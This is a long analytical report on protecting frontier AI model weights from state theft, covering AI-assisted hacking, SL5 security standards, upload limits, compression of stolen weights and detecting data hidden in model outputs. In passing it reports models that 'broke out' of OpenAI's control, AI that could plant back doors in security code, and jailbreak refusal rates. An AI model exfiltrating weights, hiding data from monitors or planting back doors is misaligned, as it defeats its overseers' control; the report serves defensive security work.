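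A separate test suggests that active defenders still make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. Evasion, which Zero Energy didn't test, has therefore hardly improved since GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%. Astra could also consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. However, "hardened" can mean different things. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in what the company called a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

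The price of a run may matter more than any single success. RAND gave an OC1 hobbyist a budget of $1,000, which would pay for about six median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. If a hobbyist's budget now buys work that used to require a professional team, the measures that earned a developer SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough, and the developer would have to keep improving its security to stay at SL3.

For now, safeguards keep most people from using the public models this way. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This protection probably won't last long. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, anyone will be able to download something like GPT-6 Astra in about spring 2027, before Anthropic's deadline for its broad upgrade. A state with its own AI industry might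 have such a model sooner.

### How AI helps the defence

The same abilities also help developers find their own weaknesses. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) argued that defenders should get advanced hacking models first, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used software by summer 2025.

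The numbers are now much larger. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. The model also helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with suggested fixes.

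That helps AI developers directly, since they run much of their computing on Linux. It also shows how many flaws there were to find. If defenders fixed 99% of the 588 unknown flaws before an attacker found them, about six would remain, and an attacker may need only one or two. But a flaw in Linux doesn't by itself let anyone reach the weights. An attacker still has to get onto the right machine, and good security has further layers beyond that.

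AI developers are better placed than most defenders to benefit. Lohn's worry about slow patching applies less to them, because they control their machines and can install patches within hours if they are willing to interrupt work. They also have their strongest models months before outsiders do. In principle, they could use that time to find and fix every flaw that an attacker with the same model would later discover. This works best for systems that change slowly. A fast-growing AI company keeps adding software, data centres and staff, and each addition can bring new mistakes. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

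AI helps less with bribery, blackmail and tampering with hardware. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. This might catch an engineer copying files, but it can't do much about a chip that was altered before it arrived. The intelligence agencies with the resources to alter chips are also the attackers most likely to want the weights.

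AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at the average company, but it may help defenders more at a developer that makes serious use of it. For most software flaws, defenders could gain the advantage over several years as developers clear the backlog of unfixed flaws. But the next few generations of models will arrive before then, while the backlog is still large and attackers have cheap tools to exploit it.

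### How likely is the next theft?

Nobody has the data to calculate the chance that a state will steal one of the next models, but a rough estimate can be more useful than none if its assumptions are clear. The question is how likely a leading state is to get the weights of a frontier model that some developer finishes by the end of 2027, while the model is still close to the best available.

The chance that a leading cyber power makes a serious attempt to steal the weights is perhaps 70% to 95%. The models are useful for hacking and increasingly for research, and such a state can run many operations of this kind. It might hold back because it can copy enough of the models' capabilities by distillation, or because it distrusts foreign models.

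If a state tries to steal model weights, its chance of success is probably 60% to 90%. The best available assessment puts two leading developers at or below SL3, a security level that RAND did not design to stop states, and no developer has firmly committed to reaching a higher level by 2027. The state can also choose which developer to target. If three models were equally good and it had an independent 30% chance of stealing each, it would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one. The main reasons for a lower estimate are that such large files are hard to move, developers now monitor their networks much more closely, and nobody has confirmed a theft of closely guarded weights.

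Multiplying the two ranges gives *q* of roughly 40% to 85% for a leading state. In the worked example, protecting today's model would then be worth about 3 to 11 months of lead, compared with 18 months if security were permanent. Readers who take Karnofsky's account of Anthropic seriously should probably put *q* in the upper half of its range, while those who think that states have already tried hard and failed should put it in the lower half.

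For models after 2027, the range has to be wider, perhaps 20% to 80%. Isolated data centres and AI defenders could make theft much harder by then, but attackers will also have better AI, and the government programme in Dean's forecast is not the default.

Criminals and ordinary insiders are a much smaller threat to any one developer. For criminals at least, the lack of known cases is evidence of this. Five leading developers went the three years to the end of 2025 without a known theft of closely guarded weights, a total of 15 developer-years. A standard rule of thumb for events that have not happened yet is to add one imaginary theft and one imaginary theft-free year to the record, which gives a risk of about 6% per developer per year. A rate above 18% would have made this record unlikely. Attack tools have improved since then, so a range of 5% to 20% seems reasonable. Against these thieves,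 protecting today's weights keeps, over a year, at least 80% of the value it would have if security were permanent, provided they can't get an equally dangerous model from another developer.

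## How does security today affect security later?

An estimate that a leading state has a 40% to 85% chance of stealing the next model leaves out the developer's influence on that chance. Security work on today's model can produce buildings, equipment and trained staff that also protect the next one. A theft can leave a spy in place, or it can frighten the developer and its government into improving security. Some of these effects raise the value of protecting today's model, and others lower it.

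### Work that takes years

Most people who have looked closely at SL5 think it would take years to reach. Ladish (2024) gave one of the longest estimates in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He had worked on Anthropic's security team and was running Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, though he hoped this was wrong. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent so much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he expected commercial motives to get companies to SL3 or perhaps SL4, but no further.

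He also thought companies would need government help just to find out whether their defences worked. A company can hire professionals to try to break in, but they can't legally do everything a state would, such as planting spies among the staff or tampering with a supplier's software.

A developer whose models don't yet need SL5 can put off the slowdown by aiming for SL5 readiness, which means preparing enough to switch on SL5 protection quickly when a model needs it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading developers, wants those developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft requirements and covers only work that a developer has to plan years ahead.

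As part of that work, rooms with access to the weights need shielding against stray radio signals. Builders should design this shielding in from the start as far as they can. The chips have to protect the weights even from an attacker who controls the rest of the computer, which current commercial chips don't fully do. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a customer that asks too late can't influence the design. The draft also has five tiers of staff vetting, and only people in the top tier could enter the most protected areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

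IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that now is an especially important time to secure data centres, because companies are building them faster than ever before. A data centre built next year without shielding will probably still be running when much stronger models need protection.

| Estimate | Time to SL5 |
|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024, citing RAND | Up to five years of research |
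| Dean, April 2025 | About 12 months from level 3, with a top-priority government effort and AI that is superhuman at cybersecurity |
| Stein-Perlman, 2025 | At least a couple of years |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The option to use SL5 within three years |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Infrastructure capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 |

These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. Stein-Perlman's figure is second-hand, and the Task Force's dates are goals rather than forecasts. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said the work should happen within one to two years and was already about three years late. No AI developer has reached SL5, so none of the estimates can be checked against a real case. Still, the only estimate clearly below two years depends on an emergency government effort.

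In the worked example, the leader finishes its next model in month 4. If it starts work on SL5 in month 0 and needs two years, that model is exposed for 20 months. If it did the slow work beforehand and needs only six months, the model is exposed for two. With a 10% chance of theft in each exposed month, this readiness cuts the chance of losing the model from 88% to 19%. It also raises the value of protecting *today's* model from about 2 months of lead to about 15, because that protection preserves the lead only if the next model stays safe for long enough.

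Some of the preparation can wait. Stein-Perlman suggested that companies concentrate on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that lets AI take over other security jobs later. AI already finds hundreds of software flaws, and within a year or two it will probably check and rewrite a developer's internal software for far less than engineers would cost today. It does much less to speed up a construction project or a chip maker's design cycle. Companies can also prepare for AI by, for example, keeping complete records of activity on their systems, since AI can look for suspicious behaviour only in records that exist.

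Leaving security work to AI carries its own risk. Dean points out that AI may eventually write most of a developer's security code and could hide back doors in it. An intruder who had tampered with today's model might get it to hide such back doors, which could weaken the protection of every later model. So a developer that plans to automate its security has an extra reason to keep intruders away from its current model, even if it doesn't much mind having a copy stolen.

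Security work is worth more if it also protects the next model. In the worked example, raising the current model's chance of staying safe from 20% to 30% delayed the rival by only 0.36 months. If the same work also raises the next model's chance from 20% to 25%, the total delay is 1.43 months, about four times as long. Someone using a fixed forecast of the next theft would count only the 0.36 months and might reject the work as too expensive. But the developer gets the extra delay only if it uses what it built to protect the next model. If it trains that model in a new data centre without the same equipment, it has to start again.

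### What a theft leaves behind

An intruder who has stolen one model is well placed to steal the next. Ladish described how Chinese hackers got many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter. They broke into its less secure contractors, then used that access to reach others. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearance list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The forms were useful for blackmail. The stolen files also helped China spot CIA officers posing as diplomats, who were missing from them because the CIA kept its records elsewhere.

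An intruder inside an AI developer could learn how the network is laid out, which passwords work and which employees have money trouble. Much of this would still be useful when the next model arrived, unless the developer found out what the intruder knew and changed it.

The stolen model itself might also help the thief. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, a US senator relayed a general's account of an authorised test in which Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems it attacked, "not in weeks, but in hours". The account is second-hand, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has made no official statement about it. But if it is even roughly right, a thief with a copy of such a model without safeguards could use it to attack the developer it came from. A state would gain less from this if it already had a strong hacking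 model of its own or could wait six months for an open-weight equivalent.

Good detection makes the next attack harder, even when the first one succeeds. State hackers rely on software flaws that nobody else has found. If defenders notice a break-in and study it, they can fix the flaw the attackers used, and Ladish said that replacing one costs millions of dollars. This effect is probably shrinking, though, because AI has made new flaws much cheaper to find.

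A theft that the victim discovers might also provoke a much stronger defence. In January 2025, Dean polled ten participants in an AI security workshop. They gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole leading American weights in 2027. They gave a 33% chance that, if the government learned China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a standard hacking test, it would intervene urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of quick discovery followed by a strong response.

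The victim of a theft may also keep it quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI reacted much more strongly in 2026, when it twice halted some of its most advanced work after its own models broke out. So a developer may well tighten its security after a theft even if the government does nothing.

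The worked example can show how much all this matters. There, keeping the next model safe delays the rival by 34 months if today's model was safe too, but by only 16 if it was not. Write r₁ for the chance that the next model stays safe if today's did, and r₀ for the chance that it stays safe if a thief got today's. Preventing today's theft is then worth

34r₁ − 16r₀ months.

The table keeps r₁ at 20% and supposes that a strong government response would give the next model an 80% chance of staying safe.

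| After a theft of today's model | Chance that the next one stays safe (r₀) | Worth of preventing today's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20% | 3.6 months |
| The intruder keeps some access | 10% | 5.2 months |
| The government responds strongly 15% of the time | 29% | 2.2 months |
| The government always responds strongly | 80% | −6.0 months |

The last figure is negative because losing today's model would shock the government into protecting the next model, which matters more. This is not a good reason to allow theft, because the calculation omits any harm the thief does with the stolen model, and a government that can help after a theft could also help before it.

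At the odds that Dean's respondents gave, the shock reduces the value of preventing the theft by about 40%, and a lingering intruder raises it by about as much. The same theft could lead to both, in which case preventing it would be worth about 3.5 months, almost the same as with a fixed forecast. A fixed forecast will overstate the value of protection for a developer that is good at removing intruders and has an attentive government, and understate it for one that seldom notices intruders.

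### If rivals see it coming

A rival that sees strong security coming has a reason to steal model weights sooner. The SL5 Task Force has published its target dates, so any intelligence service knows roughly how long it has if developers follow the plan. The same worry came up in an online debate about merging American AI developers into one national project. Such a project might lead China to try harder to steal weights before good security was in place. The reply was that an earlier theft yields a weaker model, which does less harm.

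The worked example supports that reply. Suppose preparation raises the next model's chance of staying safe from 20% to 30%, but prompts an early attack that cuts the current model's chance from 20% to 10%. Preparation still delays the rival by 1.42 months, compared with 1.96 months without the early attack. The result would be worse if the rival rushed to steal the *next* model in the last months before SL5 took effect, which is another reason to switch quickly.

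There is little direct evidence on how attackers react to visible security. A state that is already trying as hard as it can to steal the weights can't bring its attempts forward. A developer could keep its schedule for improving security secret to be safe, but then its competitors couldn't see that it was taking security seriously and would be less likely to do the same.

### The *AI 2027* forecast

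Several of these effects appear in Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, using RAND's five types of attacker. His 95% standard for weight security covers only thefts that take less than two months. A patient thief could copy the weights more slowly, and RAND's strongest attackers can spend years on one operation.

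The table gives his forecast for the leading American developer. The last two columns show how many employees have access to its most valuable recent secrets, and how many of those employees are spies or have been coerced into leaking.

| Date | Weight security | Employees with access | Spies or coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2,000 | 20 |
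| April 2027 | 3.8 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals a model called Agent-2 in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps to strengthen security, partly because of the theft and partly because AI has become so capable. The developer first closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Its next model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes, and stealing it the same way would now take more than three months. A bigger operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies expect to detect one in advance. Neither Agent-3 nor its successor, Agent-4, is stolen.

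The 27 people Dean polled at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024 were less optimistic than this. Of the 27, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal leading weights from an American company before 2030, and 17 agreed that no company would reach SL5 without both legal pressure and government help. Fifteen said a government could not get a whole leading AI project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend, while 6 said it could.

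The ten people polled in January 2025 gave a 42% chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean went further and predicted that the leading American project would meet SL5, because the scenario assumes fast AI progress and heavy government involvement. He also slightly raised the 47% chance of quick discovery. The polls were small, and people who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most security professionals do. But even they thought the scenario's good ending, with SL5 in place by the end of 2027, was less likely than not.

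The spies are another weak point. The same ten people gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after careful selection. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, cutting the group to 100 lowers the chance only to 30%. Dean expects the last spy to lose access in that cut, which is more likely than not, but there is still a substantial chance that a spy from the time of the first theft will have access to the next model.

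### Would there be only one theft?

Greenblatt, who had commented on *AI 2027* before its release, later doubted that China would stop at one theft. He thought the developer could plausibly reach SL5 by December 2027, but his best guess was that China would first steal at least the results of the reinforcement learning in Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too.

He had become less confident in limits on how fast data can leave, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might find ways to compress what they took. If a limit makes a 10-terabyte file take three months to steal, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take two weeks.

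A thief might need to steal even less than that, because it could try to extract only what reinforcement learning had added and build that into a different model. If China had already stolen Agent-2, it would have a strong model to use for this, so the first theft would have made the second easier.

Greenblatt still thought it possible that only one theft would occur. The scenario moves so fast that there is time for only a few operations lasting a month or more, and the developer trains only three main models before it reaches SL5. Slower progress would give thieves more attempts but also give the developer more time to prepare. In the worked example, a prompt second theft moves the rival's finish from month 40 to month 24, so preventing the second theft matters about as much as preventing the first.

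### The forecast against events

Nobody can yet check the forecast's central claim, because the theft it predicts is still a few months away. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were systematically extracting the abilities of American models through distillation, which does not involve stealing the weights (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

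Security is slightly behind Dean's forecast, which had the leading American developer at 3.3 by now. The assessments described in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. But the forecast gets much steeper, rising by 1.1 in the two years to December 2026 and then by 1.7 in one year. At the earlier rate, a developer now at 3.0 would reach 5 in the middle of 2030, and the top levels are probably harder to reach than the lower ones. Official standards are also at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, was still taking comments on its draft guidance for AI data centres in September, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

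AI progress was also slower at first than the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. Its adjusted dates for the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence were mid-2028 to mid-2030. On that schedule, the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 might be just early enough. But those dates were published in February, and Anthropic now considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the critical models will arrive at least a year before SL5.

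The US government has intervened without a confirmed theft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew both models. According to a source in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), one reason was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks. Using a model is also very different from having its weights. Still, the order suggests that the government might react to a real theft more readily than Dean's respondents expected.

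However, it might not react by improving security. The June order restricted who could use the models. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked leading developers to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. A pause delays a dangerous result, which helps if the developer uses the time to build better protection, but the pause alone doesn't bring any developer closer to level 5.

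## Which protective measures keep working over time?

In the worked example, ten percentage points of extra safety delayed the rival more than five times as long on the next model as on today's. A developer with a limited budget therefore has good reason to prefer measures it can keep using. Few measures carry over completely, and the developer usually keeps the equipment and trained staff but has to adjust the measure for each new model. Changes in technology or business can also make a measure useless, and some measures slow research so much that a company in a race may drop them.

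### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights fill terabytes, a developer can protect them by restricting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. If the only cable out of a data centre can carry no more than a fixed amount per day, even an intruder who controls every machine inside can't send the weights out faster than that. The shortest possible transfer time is

size of the file ÷ permitted rate.

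If outbound data is limited to 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte weight file takes at least ten days, which gives defenders time to notice. With a 1% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, they will catch about 10% of ten-day transfers but 87% of those that take 200 days. A very long delay can also make the theft pointless, because open-weight models catch up with released ones in roughly three to ten months.

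Greenblatt argued for such limits in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He reasoned that a developer's best model might produce about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, because if customers wanted far more output than that, the developer would do better to spend more on training. The total output might then be small enough that a limit could let all of it through and still stop a thief from sending out the whole weights file. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply preventing anyone from taking the weights without physically entering the data centre. He gave a 60% chance that work on limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

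Popular models probably now send out too much text for a limit on outgoing data to delay the theft of their weights by much. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's file is about the same size. A limit high enough to let through all the customers' answers would then also let a thief send out a full copy of the model in about a day. A reader of the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre, so the theft could take from about two hours to ten days.

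The developer can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. It puts a copy of a small, unimportant language model at each end of the cable. The small model predicts what the large one will write, so the cable needs to carry only the corrections. The post summarises tests of this method and some more ambitious ones from the paper *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The table assumes a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of text a day.

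| How the developer sends answers | Minimum time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day |
| Compressed with a general-purpose small model | 5 days |
| Compressed with small models specialised by topic | 10 days |
| Shortened by the large model first, then compressed (maths and coding questions) | 20 days |
| Replaced by ten yes-or-no answers that help a small model correct its own work | 250 days, if it worked reliably |

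The last method is not ready for use. On easier tests, it fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the large model could solve but the small one got wrong, and on harder tests it fixed only 7% to 38%. Shortening the answers also changes what the customer gets. The realistic gain for a busy public service is therefore about tenfold, and it requires running an extra model on both sides of the cable.

Upload limits should work much better for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because a few thousand researchers read far less text than a billion customers. Greenblatt also suggested putting the researchers' computers next to the data centre, inside an outer upload limit, because much of their data never needs to go any further. Stealing an unreleased model gives a thief the longest lead, so the limit is tightest where theft would do the most damage. That advantage will shrink if developers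 connect large numbers of AI research agents to outside systems.

The equipment that limits outgoing data can protect one model after another, and a larger model takes longer to steal. But the limit has to cover all copies of the weights together. If ten data centres each hold a full copy, a thief could take a different tenth from each and combine them. A company that adds data centres, or starts selling images and video, has to recalculate its limits, or they will stop protecting the weights without anyone noticing. According to the compression post, Anthropic already uses such limits.

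### How small can a thief make the file?

The formula depends on an accurate figure for the size of the file. Developers already compress their models to two to four times less than full size so that they run more cheaply, but they can't go much further without making the model slow or much less capable. A thief can compress the model further, because a stolen copy doesn't have to work until it arrives, and extra training can then repair some of the damage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and concluded that a thief could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller and cut the transfer from months to days.

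They measured the damage on two small open-weight models with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Reduction in size | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 8 times | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 14 times | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 28 times | 48.4% | 56.5% |
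| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 5 times | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 7 times | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 11 times | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The smaller model lost less than two points when compressed 14-fold, which the paper rounds up to 16. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold, but Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether better models are harder to compress. They expect large models to be easier to compress, because a model with 70 billion weights kept its numbers almost unchanged at 160-fold, but they did not test whether that model could still answer questions. The evidence for compression of about 14-fold is fairly good, at least for small models, but the evidence for 100-fold is weak.

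These factors are also relative to a full-size file with 16 bits per weight. If a developer already stores its weights in 4 bits, the file is a quarter of that size, and a thief could shrink it only by a further factor of about 3.5 to reach the same level of compression.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long an intruder would take to transfer a stolen GPT-4-sized model if the data had to be hidden in the model's ordinary answers. Their assumptions imply the following times.

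| What users receive | Full-size file | File 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image a day | 118 days | Under 4 days |

The drop in transfer time from months to days depends on compressing the weights by a factor of 32, which Brown and colleagues call extreme. It also depends on the service sending images. Adding one image per user per day shortens the transfer by a factor of about 50, more than the compression does. A developer could therefore slow a theft considerably by generating images on machines separate from those that hold the weights of its most valuable model.

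They also assumed that defenders have only a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any day. The thief would then succeed 83% of the time in the text-only case with the compressed file. If the daily chance were 1%, the thief would succeed only 15% of the time. Compression is therefore a strong reason to improve monitoring as well as tighten limits.

A developer should base its daily limit on outgoing data on the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief. At 100 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte file takes ten days to steal, but if the thief can compress it to a fourteenth of its size, it takes about 17 hours. To make the theft take ten days again, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 7 gigabytes a day.

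### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights themselves. One is to train the model so that its weights have fewer regular patterns that compression can use. This made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, so a ten-day transfer would take at most 11 days. The developer would have to repeat the training for every model.

Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a capable thief could easily undo this for a single layer of a small model. Restoring a whole model was much harder, so rearrangement might still slow a thief down. But that delay depends on thieves not finding a better way to reassemble the pieces, and they will have steadily better AI to help them find one.

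The researchers thought most highly of forensic watermarks, which are faint patterns in the weights that record where and when a particular copy was in use. Their version takes about a tenth of a second to compute on one chip and adds no noticeable cost for the developer. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could still read the whole record without errors. They did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose, and heavy compression might also damage it.

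A watermark helps only after a theft, by showing which data centre lost the weights so that the developer can fix the weakness there before the next model arrives. But somebody has to find the stolen copy and examine its weights first. That could happen if criminals published the model, but an intelligence service would keep its copy to itself.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

An upload limit has to let the model's answers to customers through, so an intruder might try to hide parts of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make this kind of theft much slower.

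A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the process and should get almost the same answer. An attacker who hides data in an answer would have to change some of its tokens. In the proposed scheme, the developer records each question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted computer rechecks a random sample. It flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose with the recorded seed.

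The answers match almost, but not exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are doing. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens with more than one plausible choice. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these differences.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers without tripping the alarm. Copying a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what even a very clever intruder could hide, so it is stronger evidence than a test against a few known tricks. But if the thief could compress the file to a fourteenth of its size, copying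 it would take only about two weeks.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in its summary and as 0.01% in its list of results. If a developer handled a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, and checked one token in a hundred, it would get 500,000 false alarms a day at the lower rate and 50 million at the higher. That is too many for people to read, so the developer would need software to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how best to do this, since it depends on how the thief spreads out the data.

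The amount of computing needed looks manageable. A model can check a finished answer in a single pass, which takes several times less computing than writing it, and checking a sample of answers is enough to catch a large transfer. Protecting the computer that does the checking is harder. The scheme also relies on the intruder being unable to alter the records, predict which answers the developer will check, or send data out by another route. By itself, it only raises an alarm. To block a transfer, the developer would have to hold answers back until they passed, which would slow the service.

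The method should carry over to any later model that chooses tokens in this way, although it needs recalibrating for each new model or software change. Unlike most security measures, it also catches faults in the service, such as a server running the wrong version of a model, so a company has a reason to maintain it even when nobody is worried about theft.

### Encrypted processing and secure weight modules

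The measures so far assume that an intruder has already reached the weights. Hardware protection is meant to prevent that. A developer can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the computer then can normally read them. With encrypted processing, or confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only in a sealed area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip receives the key only after supplying proof of what software it is running.

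More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects for *AI Security Priorities* and put encrypted processing fourth in importance. Cloud companies and chip makers already sell versions of it, but the agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use. Developers have trouble managing the keys for thousands of chips, and their security teams need ways to monitor a sealed system and investigate a break-in without opening it. Most work has focused on running finished models, which leaves training and fine-tuning less well protected. The agenda says researchers still need to measure thoroughly how much encrypted processing slows computation, so any estimate of the slowdown would be a guess.

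Current chips also fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia AI chips, the seal depends partly on the computer's main processor. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an intruder might combine them in a way that leaks data. Having the chip also check the order of operations might prevent this, but so far that exists only as a research design.

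The same experts ranked a secure weight module eighth. This would be a tamper-resistant device built to guard weights. In 2024 RAND had recommended research on a similar device, modelled on the small ones that guard cryptographic keys but with an interface designed for AI. Other machines could then get the model's answers but not its weights. A key is tiny, however, while a module for a leading model would need to hold terabytes and run very fast.

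Hardware protection is slow to arrive but can last for years. Once the chips in a data centre can keep weights secret, they can protect every model that runs on them. But all of those models then depend on the same design, so a flaw that software can't fix would expose each new model until the developer replaced the chips. A module built around one model's size or structure might also be useless for the next model, in which case an expensive long-term investment would protect only one generation.

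### Fewer people with access

In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one would steal the weights was 64%. With ten equally trustworthy employees, it falls to 18%. Requiring two people to approve every important action reduces the risk further, because a theft then takes two willing employees. The chance of having at least two is about 26% among 50 employees and less than 2% among ten. These figures assume that the employees decide independently, which may not hold if an intelligence service recruits them one after another.

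Most researchers can work without the weights themselves, as Brundage argued, if they can question a model, train it further and study the results. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers much of this through an interface called Tinker. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that defending the servers behind such an interface would be far easier than stopping researchers from misusing direct access. The same arrangement would work for AI agents that do research, which matters because a company may soon have far more agents than employees. With this arrangement, someone could still train the model for a dangerous purpose, or use it to practise tricking the systems that monitor other AIs.

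An interface remains useful when the model behind it changes, since researchers can keep using the same tools. The main threat is that researchers will want exceptions for convenience whenever the interface doesn't support a new experiment, and a few dozen exceptions could restore most of the original risk.

For people who still need access, the draft SL5 standard requires an insider-threat programme. Staff from security, personnel and legal departments share warning signs and can suspend someone's access. People in sensitive roles must report foreign contacts and travel plans, and those closest to the weights accept restrictions on later jobs. The company repeats its background checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the role. The programme also protects later models, because many of the same people will work on them. But in the worked example, the leader trains two further models in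 eight months, which is shorter than the gap between checks, so the company would have to rely mainly on continuous monitoring in between. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of this monitoring would be legal under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The draft combines these measures in one design, mainly for a company that is close to automating its AI research. The design has two protected areas, one inside the other. The outer area is a network with no connection to the internet, where staff work and AI agents run experiments. It can include several buildings, joined by encrypted links that use equipment from two suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's equipment doesn't expose the traffic. The inner area consists of "weight enclaves", which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights.

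Only tested and digitally signed software can run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Even if an intruder got the weights past that limit, the weights would still be in a network with no outside connection. The protected rooms can't contain wireless equipment, and two approved people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

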